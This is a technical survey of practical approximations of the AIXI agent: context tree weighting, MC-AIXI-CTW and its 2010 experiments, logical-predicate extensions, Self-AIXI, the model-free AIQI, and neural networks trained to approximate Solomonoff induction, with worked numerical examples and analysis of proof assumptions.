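The agent represents each action, observation and reward as a string of bits, so predicting a percept means predicting its bits one after another. The simplest way to do this is to count. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives the probability that the next bit is a 1 as

$$P(1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

With no data, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is ½. It rises to ¾ after a single 1 and to 21/22 after ten ones in a row. It never reaches 0 or 1, so every finite sequence of bits has a nonzero probability.

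A prediction suffix tree keeps separate counts for different contexts, where a context is a string of the most recent bits. For example, a tree might have one set of counts for when the last bit was 1 and two sets for when it was 0, depending on whether the bit before that was 0 or 1. A tree can therefore use a long memory in some situations and a short one in others.

The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it needs a prior over trees. Each tree has a binary code that starts at the root, with a 1 for each node that splits and a 0 for each node that stops. Nodes at the maximum depth $D$ get no digit because they can't split. The prior weight of a tree $M$ is $2^{-\Gamma(M)}$, where $\Gamma(M)$ is the length of its code. If the maximum depth is 3, the tree above has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. If the maximum depth is 2, its code is 101 and its weight is 1/8. The weights of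 all the trees add up to 1.

The number of trees roughly squares with each extra level. For maximum depths of 1 to 5, there are 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees. The experiments used maximum depths from 32 to 96, which rules out updating the trees one by one.

### Averaging over all the trees at once

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published a way around this in 1995. Context tree weighting keeps one full tree of depth $D$ with counts at every node, and computes a weighted probability $P_w$ at each node $n$ from the bits seen in that context:

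$$P_w^n=\begin{cases}P_{kt}^n & \text{at depth } D\\[4pt] \tfrac12\,P_{kt}^n+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $P_{kt}^n$ is the probability that the simple counting rule assigns to those bits, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two contexts that are one bit longer. The first term covers the case where the right tree stops at this node, and the second covers the case where it splits. Expanding the recursion from the root gives a sum with one term for each tree $M$, weighted by $2^{-\Gamma(M)}$.

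A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom. At depth 96, that is 97 nodes per tree, while going through the trees separately would take on the order of $2^{2^{96}}$ steps. The method is still in use. *Hacking Generative Perplexity (2026)* applies a 20-bit version to evaluate text.

With a maximum depth of 1, the calculation can be done by hand because there are only two trees, each with a prior weight of ½. The unsplit tree has a single set of counts, and the split tree has one set for bits that follow a 0 and another for bits that follow a 1. Suppose the starting context is 0 and the next four bits are 1, 0, 1, 0.

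- **Unsplit tree:** the four bits get probabilities ½, ¼, ½ and ⅜ in turn, and the product is 3/128.
- **Split tree:** the bits that followed a 0 were 1 and 1, with probability ½ × ¾ = ⅜. The bits that followed a 1 were 0 and 0, also with probability ⅜. The product is 9/64, or 18/128.

The weighted probability at the root is half of 3/128 plus half of 18/128, which is 21/256. The split tree accounts for 18 parts in 21 of this, so its posterior probability is 6/7. The last bit was 0, and after a 0 the split tree has seen two ones and no zeros, so it gives the next bit a probability of 5/6 of being 1. The unsplit tree gives ½. The mixture's prediction is

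$$\tfrac67\times\tfrac56+\tfrac17\times\tfrac12=\tfrac{11}{14}\approx0.79$$

Two changes make this method suitable for an agent. The agent uses the bits of its actions as context but doesn't predict them, since it chooses them itself. Each bit of the percept also gets its own tree, so that the agent doesn't confuse, say, the third bit of the observation with the first bit of the reward. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), used a single tree for all the bits. The later version with separate trees did at least as well, and slightly better in some domains.

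Context trees are a very different class of hypotheses from programs. Suppose an environment gives a reward only at every thousandth step. A very short program can count to a thousand, so AIXI would learn the pattern quickly. A tree would have to look back over a thousand steps, and with a context of 96 bits it can only learn that rewards are rare.

### Planning by sampling

Exhaustive planning is infeasible even with this simpler model. In the largest test domain, an action and a percept together take up 26 bits, so planning four steps ahead would require considering up to $2^{104}$ sequences, or about $2\times10^{31}$. The agent instead used 500 samples to make its decisions there.

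ρUCT extends UCT, an algorithm that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006 and that did well in computer Go. UCT assumes that the planner knows the current state of the world. ρUCT uses the agent's whole history instead, and draws the next percept from a predictive model ρ, here the mixture of context trees. It builds a search tree in which decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, alternate with chance nodes, where the model produces a percept. Each simulation has four steps:

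1. **Select.** Start at the present and move down the search tree, choosing an action at each decision node and drawing a percept from the model at each chance node.
2. **Expand.** On reaching a future that is not yet in the search tree, add a node for it.
3. **Simulate.** From there, take random actions and draw percepts from the model until the planning horizon of $m$ steps.
4. **Update.** Add up the rewards and use the total to adjust the average value at every node along the path.

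When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward across its simulations. The search can stop after any number of simulations and still return an action. As that number grows, the estimates converge to the values that exhaustive planning over the same horizon would give.

During the first step, the search has to divide its effort between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. It picks the action with the highest score

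$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward found so far after action $a$, scaled by the horizon and the range of possible rewards, α to β. The second is a bonus that depends on how often the search has visited this history, $T(h)$, and how often it has then tried $a$, $T(ha)$. The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times, trying left 90 times with a scaled average of 0.6 and right 10 times with an average of 0.5. With $C=1$ and natural logarithms, left scores 0.83 and right scores 1.18, so the search tries right next. If it had tried left 60 times and right 40 times with the same averages, the scores would be 0.88 and 0.84, and it would try left.

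The simulated percepts also update the context trees, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn along the way. AIXI weighs the value of information in the same way, though here only up to the horizon. After each simulation, the program reverses the updates to restore the trees to their real state.

### The experiments of 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small domains, most of them standard problems in which the agent has only partial information. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door to the gold and a penalty of 100 for opening the door to the tiger. It can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the correct location 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and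 must stand up before opening a door. The reward for finding the gold is 30.

The other domains included two mazes, a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent could not see where it was, and tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. The agent also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeated rock after winning with it, and Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, against an opponent who played an optimal strategy. The agent started with no knowledge of any rules. It first learned a model while exploring, and the researchers then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration.

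The researchers compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other general learning agents. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in 1996, also divides histories into contexts, and splits a context when a statistical test finds a difference in the expected reward. Active-LZ, by Vivek Farias and colleagues, bases its predictions on Lempel–Ziv data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW did as well as or better than both in all eight domains where the researchers compared them. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and the researchers could not run it on tic-tac-toe because it lists every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well in most domains, but its tests for splits took so long that it was limited to 50,000 steps in two days. No public version of U-Tree existed, so the researchers wrote their own and tuned it for each domain.

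The comparison measured performance against the amount of experience, which favors an agent that learns from little data and uses a lot of computation on each move. On small domains, MC-AIXI-CTW generally needs more computation per decision than the other two agents because it has to search before every action.

This table gives the resources the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally, and its average reward per step. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the tree search with one-step rollouts, which try each first action and then act at random up to the horizon.

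| Domain | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Search time per decision | Reward with tree search | Reward with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
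| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The scores are averages per step. A win in tic-tac-toe is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no agent can average more than 0.67. Kuhn poker took five million steps, a hundred times as many as Extended Tiger. This is probably because the best possible average in Kuhn poker is only 1/18 of a chip per round, which is small compared with the chips that change hands in any single round, so an agent is slow to learn the difference between good and bad play.

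Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. A planner that assumes random actions after standing up predicts that it may open the tiger's door, so it gives standing up a low value. It scored −0.97 per step, close to the −1 that an agent would get by listening forever. In six of the other domains, the two planners scored within 0.03 of each other. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of domains, where learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. Most of these results are therefore evidence for context tree weighting, and only one or two provide much evidence about ρUCT.

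The ninth domain was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze that it sees only in part, sensing the walls around it, any food or ghosts in a straight line from it, and whether there is food within a few squares. It improved with more experience and with more simulations per move. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, as it should have, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Its short memory may be part of the reason, since 96 bits at 26 bits per step cover less than four steps. The researchers did not run U-Tree or Active-LZ on Pac-Man, and nobody knows the best possible score, so the result doesn't show how good the agent was.

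These scores are now of historical interest. In 2010, they showed that an agent built directly on AIXI's formula could learn several different games from a stream of bits.

### What the guarantees assume

Veness and colleagues also proved that the agent's model learns, under assumptions that AIXI does not make. The environment must have bounded memory, meaning that the next percept depends only on the latest action and the last $n$ steps, and the context trees must be deep enough to cover those steps. The environment must also be stationary, so that the same recent history always leads to the same probabilities. For any fixed policy, the average squared error in the agent's value estimates then shrinks at a rate of $\log b/b$ over $b$ steps.

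To show that the agent also acts well, they had to assume that the environment is also ergodic, meaning that some policy makes every possible stretch of $n$ steps come up again and again, so no mistake is permanent. For a countable class of such environments, they proved that the average reward of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible as the agent's lifetime grows. They admit that applying this theorem to their own agent isn't completely rigorous, because the counting rule in effect averages over a continuous range of probabilities, which makes the class uncountable. They suggest that replacing this range with a fine grid would give much the same behavior and fit the theorem.

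The guarantee therefore does not cover environments with traps, which AIXI's definition allows. Strictly, it does not cover some of the test domains either. In Tiger, everything the agent has heard since it last opened a door is relevant, however long ago that was, so no fixed length of memory is quite enough. But in practice a few listens carry nearly all the information, and the agent did well.

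The theorem about good actions also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, which no program could do here. MC-AIXI-CTW planned between 2 and 12 steps ahead. Its planning ignores any benefit that comes after that, so it has no reason to give up reward for information that is useful only later, like the impatient agent that never tries going right. The researchers had to make it explore by taking random actions, with a probability that fell over time. In Pac-Man almost every action was random at first, and after 100,000 steps 37% still were. The researchers list this as one of the agent's two main limitations, and say that a better solution may be necessary for harder problems.

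The other limitation is the class of models. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. With unlimited simulations and a long enough horizon, the agent would become Bayes-optimal for its mixture of trees, but it still could not represent most of the environments that AIXI considers.

### Better questions about the past

A context tree branches on the last bit, then the one before it, and so on. Veness and colleagues had already pointed out that the method works just as well if each node tests some other yes-or-no property of the history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, used this idea to build an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its nodes test predicates in a formal logic, such as whether the infection rate in some part of a population is above a certain level.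 One such predicate can summarise a stretch of history much too long for a 96-bit context.

Their main test was controlling an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts. At each step the agent sees test results for some of the people. It can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the network, or quarantine 20% to 100% of it for one step, starting with the best-connected people. Quarantine reduces the reward by 1 per person per step and vaccination by 0.5. Each positive test also reduces the reward, and ending the epidemic adds 2 per person.

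The researchers generated 1,489 predicates, far too many for the agent to use at once, so they looked for those that help predict when a particular reward is likely. Their program took 500 random groups of eight predicates, built a decision diagram for each group, and removed any predicate that never changed the outcome. The agent then used the predicates that remained most often.

The agent learned sensible policies. When a dose of vaccine only halved the chance of infection, it quarantined people almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. When a dose cut the chance to a tenth, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments. U-Tree and another method based on decision trees did not improve at all on this problem.

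However, the agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses have no effect. None of the predicates contained enough information for it to learn this. The way predicates were selected mattered as much as their content. When the researchers selected them with a random forest, a standard statistical method, the agent's performance got worse during training and it showed no clear pattern of behaviour. The larger class of models therefore helps only if somebody has supplied predicates that capture the relevant information and the selection method picks them.

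Yang-Zhao and colleagues wrote that finding a good practical approximation of AIXI was still an open problem twenty years after Hutter introduced the theory. Ng, one of those colleagues, had also co-written the 2010 paper in which Veness and others claimed to answer yes to a much easier open question, whether the theory could guide the design of practical algorithms at all.

### Adding models while the agent runs

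Φ-AIXI-CTW chooses its predicates at the start and cannot change them. If the right ones are missing, more data won't help. AIXI doesn't have this problem in computable environments, because its mixture contains all of them from the beginning. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) tried to address Φ-AIXI-CTW's limitation in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* by letting a human operator supply new models while the agent is running.

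It is hard to decide how much weight to give a new model, because the existing models' weights depend on how well they predicted past rewards and the new one has no record. The agent DynamicHedgeAIXI treats the new model as if it had predicted exactly as well as the whole mixture so far. The new model can then quickly dominate the mixture if it predicts well, and it does little harm if it predicts badly. For example, suppose models A and B start with a weight of 1 each, and A gave the first reward a probability of 0.8 while B gave it 0.2. Their weights are now 0.8 and 0.2. The mixture gave the reward a probability of 0.5, so model C enters with a weight of 0.5. As shares of the total, A has 53%, B has 13% and C has 33%.

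The authors proved a bound on the total squared difference between the agent's value estimates and those of a sequence of models, where each switch must be to a model that has just arrived:

$$4kH^3r_{\max}^2\log N$$

Here $k$ is the number of switches in the sequence, $H$ the planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ the highest reward and $N$ the number of models the agent has ever received. Because the bound depends on $N$ only through a logarithm, adding many useless models loosens it only slightly. But the bound is an average over histories that the sequence of models would generate, so it gives no guarantee if all the models supplied describe the real environment poorly.

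In the experiments, a program changed the set of models without a human operator. Every 4,000 steps, it removed the model with the lowest weight and added one with a slightly larger share of informative predicates. That share started at 5%. On the epidemic problem and a small taxi-driving task, the agent learned almost nothing at first and improved as better models were added. It learned faster than a version in which each new model took on the weight of the one it replaced, and both versions did far better than the decision-tree methods. On rock-paper-scissors, which needs only two predicates, the agent was less stable than U-Tree but eventually reached optimal play.

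Yang-Zhao and colleagues called this the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far. They said its main weakness is that it moves "a huge burden of learning to the human expert". A person who already understands the problem has to supply much of the generality that AIXI gets from its prior. The researchers propose to automate part of this work by having programs generate and select the predicates.

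Language models offer another source of hypotheses. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to write many small programs, each of which predicts some part of how a video game behaves. The system multiplies the programs' weighted predictions, where AIXI would add them, and passes the result to a planner. It learned models of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few observations, and the planner could use them on levels it had not seen. PoE-World is not an approximation of AIXI, and it considers only the programs that a language model writes. But its hypotheses are real programs, unlike context trees, and no human expert has to supply them.

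MC-AIXI-CTW has become a baseline for newer agents. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) ran it again on three of the 2010 domains, where it did worse than their own agent on a limited computing budget. Their agent uses context tree weighting to predict future reward directly and does no planning.

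## Can learned predictions replace planning and a world model?

MC-AIXI-CTW, a context-tree agent from 2010, learns a model of its environment and searches that model for a good plan. It has to search again before every action, and much of the earlier work is wasted when a new percept arrives. DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero reduce this waste by training a neural network to predict which moves the search will choose, so that later searches start from a better guess. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea to its limit with Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions and searches only one step ahead for the best action.

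### An agent that predicts itself

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ (zeta), over policies. Each policy in ζ is a hypothesis about how the agent itself behaves:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

The weights ω shift by Bayes' rule, as those of the environments do, but in response to the agent's own actions.

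Together the two mixtures predict the agent's whole future, with ξ supplying the percepts and ζ the actions. Let $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action for which this number is highest:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

AIXI's formula alternates averages over percepts with maxima over actions, up to the horizon. Self-AIXI keeps the first maximum and replaces the later ones with averages. This matters in practice because a program can estimate an average by sampling futures but has to search for a maximum.

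Suppose the agent plays many rounds in a maze it already knows. At the first junction, going right earns 0.7 and ends the round. Going left leads to a second junction, where one exit earns 1 and the other earns 0. AIXI would go left, since it plans to take the good exit. Self-AIXI has to predict which exit it will take. Say ζ contains two policies, one that always takes the good exit, with weight 0.2, and one that picks an exit at random, with weight 0.8. The predicted probability of the good exit is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so Self-AIXI values going left at 0.6 and goes right for 0.7.

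Suppose that some rounds start at the second junction. The agent takes the good exit there, because maximising over one step is enough to choose 1 over 0. The predicted probability of the good exit rises to 0.67 after one such round and to 0.75 after two. Left is now worth more than right, so the agent switches to left at the first junction. The improvement has spread from the second junction back to the first without any planning over two steps.

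Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, in the sense that the expected gap between the best achievable value under ξ and Self-AIXI's value goes to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI produces in any environment in the class. They chose AIXI as the standard because AIXI fails the stronger forms of asymptotic optimality. Self-AIXI is as uncomputable as AIXI if its mixtures contain all programs.

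### Sink or swim

The proof needs two assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies in ζ. Otherwise ζ might never learn to predict the agent. This is a problem because the policy depends on ζ and may be harder to compute than anything in the class. Catt and colleagues listed this as a limitation and left finding suitable classes to future work.

The other assumption, which they called "sensible off-policy", concerns actions the agent does not take. The shortfall of the predicted behaviour is the best achievable value under ξ minus the value of behaving as ζ predicts. On average, the shortfall after the worst possible next action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. With γ = 0.99, the first shortfall can be at most about one per cent larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except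 in exotic cases.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected that this assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". His counterexample is an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, crossing 0.9 and drowning 0. If ζ assigns probability 0.5 to sinking, jumping in is worth 0.45, so the agent stays. It would certainly swim if it jumped, but it can't learn this while it stays on the island, so it never leaves.

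If we ignore discounting during the swim, these numbers give a shortfall of 0.40 after staying and 0.45 after jumping. The two differ by more than 12 per cent, so the condition fails. This is an ordinary case, the same as the maze but without the rounds that start at the second junction. AIXI would jump because it assumes it will carry out its own plan.

The first assumption was easier to repair. Reflective oracles are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that may consult the same device. Wyeth pointed out that they give a class of policies that contains the agent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues worked this out formally in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), but noted that nobody had shown the off-policy condition to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes. Wyeth also tried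 to replace the condition with a more transparent one, but later marked his theorem as broken because his proof had overlooked that the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They changed MC-AIXI-CTW, which simulates the future by taking random actions, so that a second set of context trees predicted the agent's actions instead. They ran each version once for 10,000 steps in each of five of the 2010 domains. The self-predicting version did much better in three of them: 1.08 against −1.0 in the cheese maze, 0.5 against −0.29 in Tiger, and 0.24 against 0 on the 4 × 4 grid. The two versions did not differ significantly in Kuhn poker or rock-paper-scissors.

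This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from single runs. Both versions also used tree search, with 500 simulations per decision, so the experiment tested self-prediction as an aid to planning, not as a substitute for it. The baseline also did oddly poorly. In 2010, Veness and his co-authors had reported 1.28 in the cheese maze after only 2,500 steps of experience, with the same number of simulations. Too little exploration may explain the difference, since the schedule in the later experiment produces only about 200 random actions in the entire run.

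### Predicting the reward directly

Self-AIXI still learns a model of its environment, which makes it a model-based agent. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free: the agent learns from experience how much reward each action tends to bring, and never predicts what it will observe. Whether such an agent could be optimal in general environments had long been an open problem. Kim and Lee solved it with AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. ("Q" is the usual symbol for the value of an action.)

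AIQI predicts its own return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards to come. Since it cannot wait forever to see how a prediction turned out, it counts only the next $H$ rewards, and it rounds the sum down to one of $M$ levels:

$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\left(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{t+H-1}\right),\qquad z_t=\lfloor M R_t\rfloor/M$$

With γ = 0.5, $H=3$ and $M=10$, the rewards 1, 0, 1 give a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which rounds down to 0.6.

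The natural way to learn such predictions would be to write each return into the history next to its action and have a Bayesian mixture predict the next one, but a return is known only after later rewards arrive. At step 13, for example, the return of step 12 still depends on the rewards of steps 13 and 14, which do not exist yet.

Kim and Lee therefore insert a return only at every $N$-th step, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. For example, with $N=4$ and $H=3$, AIQI predicts the return of step 13 from a copy of the history that includes the returns of steps 1, 5 and 9. The return of step 9 depends on the rewards of steps 9, 10 and 11, which the agent has already received. For step 14, AIQI uses another copy, with the returns of steps 2, 6 and 10. It thus needs $N$ separate predictors, which it uses in rotation. Each is a mixture over many possible return-predictors and treats actions and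 percepts only as context.

AIQI uses these predictions to compute the expected return of each action. It takes the action with the highest expected return with probability $1-\tau$ and a random action with probability $\tau$, which is the ε-greedy rule of ordinary reinforcement learning with exploration rate $\tau$. It does no simulation or planning. AIQI learns from the returns of its own past behaviour, so when its choices improve, the returns improve too, and its later predictions reflect this.

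### From single steps to a whole policy

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. For any tolerance ε, one can set its parameters so that, with probability one, its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable in every environment of the class. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for a tolerance below ¼. Kim and Lee also proved that AIQI's value under AIXI's mixture comes within ε of the best achievable.

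The proof faces the same difficulty as the island example. AIQI checks only whether its next action is best, given how it will behave afterwards. An agent can pass this test at every step it actually takes and still be far from optimal.

Exploration solves part of the problem. AIQI takes every action with a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. With two actions and τ = 0.1, that minimum is 0.05, so any particular sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 1 in 8,000. AIQI's predictions become accurate on the histories it produces, by the same Blackwell-Dubins theorem that gives on-policy value convergence for AIXI. Every short continuation keeps some minimum probability, so the predictions must become accurate on those continuations too. On the island, the agent sometimes jumps in by chance, swims, and learns to expect that result.

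What remains is to add up the steps. Let the one-step gap $\delta_1$ be the value of the best next action minus the value of AIQI's policy, assuming in both cases that AIQI's policy continues afterwards. Let $\delta_\infty$ be the full shortfall against the best possible policy. Kim and Lee show that for some action $a'$

$$\delta_\infty(h)\le \delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(h\,a'e')\big]$$

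where $e'$ is the percept that follows $a'$. The shortfall now is at most the one-step gap now plus the discounted shortfall one step later. The same inequality applies to that later shortfall. Using it $L$ times gives

$$\delta_\infty(h)\le\gamma^L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_1\text{ after }l\text{ steps}]$$

If each expected one-step gap is at most $d$, the sum is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, and the leftover term $\gamma^L$ shrinks as $L$ grows. The expectations are over hypothetical futures that the agent may rarely enter, so the predictions must be accurate there too. Making $N$ larger than $H$ allows for this, because the agent can then evaluate its predictors up to $N-H$ steps ahead without needing returns that are still unknown.

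The proof divides the error tolerance ε equally among five sources of error: the distant future beyond $L$, the rewards after $H$, the rounding, the random actions, and the predictions. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, AIQI then needs a horizon of 917 steps, 10,000 levels of return and 1,307 separate predictors, and it may take a random action at most once in 10,000 steps on average. The proof considers sequences of up to 391 actions. If there are two actions to choose from, the guaranteed minimum probability of a sequence of that length is below 1 in $10^{1600}$. The theorem shows that the shortfall eventually becomes small, but doesn't bound how long this takes.

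### What AIQI cannot do without

AIXI only needs the true environment to be in its mixture, and it does not have to model itself. AIQI does not need a world model, but its predictors must include the true distribution of its own returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on the predictors. This requirement is a grain of truth condition, and reflective oracles can satisfy it.

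AIQI also fails when it learns from another policy's data. Kim and Lee prove this using an environment with short episodes and a reward only at the end of each. The reward is 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 and later deviates, and a small amount, such as 0.3, if it starts with any other action. Suppose AIQI learns from a policy that sticks with action 1 in only 15 per cent of the episodes it starts that way. In this data, starting with action 1 yields 0.15 on average, while starting with any other action yields 0.3. AIQI therefore rates action 1 as the worse start, although choosing it at every step would yield 1 in every episode.

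The record contains enough information to do better, because some episodes show that an unbroken run of action 1 earns a reward of 1. An agent with a world model can learn this rule from anyone's behaviour and then plan with it. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy can learn to act optimally from such a record in every environment of the class, then AIXI does too. AIQI learns how well the observed policy did, not how well an agent could do.

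The proof for AIQI applies almost unchanged to Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee add the same random exploration to Self-AIXI, which removes the need for the sensible off-policy assumption. The modified agent is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, with an ε that depends on the rate of exploration. It still has to belong to its own class of policies. The theorem covers only the modified agent, so the original claim that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI without deliberate exploration remains unproved. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a later study of Self-AIXI, likewise notes that the agent must still explore enough to gather the data it needs.

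### AIQI-CTW against MC-AIXI-CTW

AIQI-CTW is a working version of AIQI that uses context trees to predict returns. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, using eight random seeds for each. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time in all three.

However, MC-AIXI-CTW had only a small search budget. The table below compares that budget with what the agent needed in 2010 to play optimally or nearly so.

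| Domain | Simulations per decision, 2010 | Simulations per decision, 2026 | Steps of learning, 2010 | Steps of learning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 5,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 250 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 500 | 40 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

AIQI-CTW learned for 100,000 steps in each domain. Kim and Lee made some of these cuts to keep the running time manageable, and they acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment therefore shows that AIQI-CTW needs less computation on these games. It doesn't show which agent would play better if both had ample computation. It also doesn't show which would do better on tasks where rewards come much later, since the longest horizon was 12 steps.

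The experiment also does not test the theorem. Kim and Lee set $N$ equal to $H$, which removes the extra steps the proof relies on, and used 9 or 13 levels of return. Context trees are not guaranteed to contain the true distribution of the agent's returns.

### Training networks on random programs

Self-AIXI and AIQI rely mostly on prediction instead of planning, so they need a strong predictor. Context trees are fast but use only a short stretch of the past. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

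Solomonoff's prior $M$ is impossible to compute but easy to sample from by running random programs. A network can then train on the programs' outputs by predicting each next symbol, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the network's predictions match those of $M$. The network never sees the programs, but it learns to make predictions in a single pass that would otherwise require a sum over all of them.

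Some programs run forever, so in practice running time, memory and output length need limits. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the frequencies in the data converge to $M$ as the number of samples grows and these limits rise. For networks, they used a normalised version of $M$, whose predictions add up to one. For a network to converge too, it must be large enough to represent the answer, and training must find that answer. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

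They also proved that the programs can be sampled in any computable way, not only by fair coin flips, provided that every program has some chance of appearing and that the probability of any one program's opening bits goes to zero as more bits are fixed. The result is Solomonoff's prior for a different universal machine. This let them sample interesting programs 137 times as often as before.

The experiments used programs written in BrainPhoque, a seven-instruction language the researchers adapted from an existing minimalist one. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, including Transformers, the design behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time while keeping a memory of earlier symbols.

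The networks were first trained on sequences from random context trees, where context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. The largest Transformer matched that answer, and the largest LSTM came close. This is the paper's best evidence that a network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture, because the right answer is known. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the largest Transformer did best.

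The random programs had no exact answer to compare with, so the researchers calculated an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, using a shortened form of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the bound is loose, so the result does not show how close the networks came to the ideal. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the 15 algorithmic tasks, which they had never seen. They failed to generalise when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256.

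Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes this kind of inference, because a predictor can achieve a low loss by exploiting statistical regularities without weighting hypotheses by the length of their programs. The objection is fair for language models, whose training data come from people. It is weaker for networks trained on data from random programs, which do follow such a weighting, but even then a low loss on short sequences does not show how the network will predict longer ones.

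### Small errors in rare places

A trained network will always fall short of the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this can increase prediction error. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess loss in bits, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over the training distribution. The extra squared error of its predictions, averaged over environments in the same way, is at most about $0.7\eta$. In a single environment with prior weight $w$, however, the extra error can be of the order of $\eta/w$.

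Their construction shows how this happens in an environment that always produces the same sequence. The sequence's opening symbols have a probability of about one in a million under the training distribution. After this opening, a modified version of the network guesses the next 1,000 binary symbols by coin flip. On average this adds less than 0.001 bits to the loss, too little to notice in training. In the environment, each of the 1,000 guesses adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of 500. If the environment's prior weight is also about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error there would be below 14.

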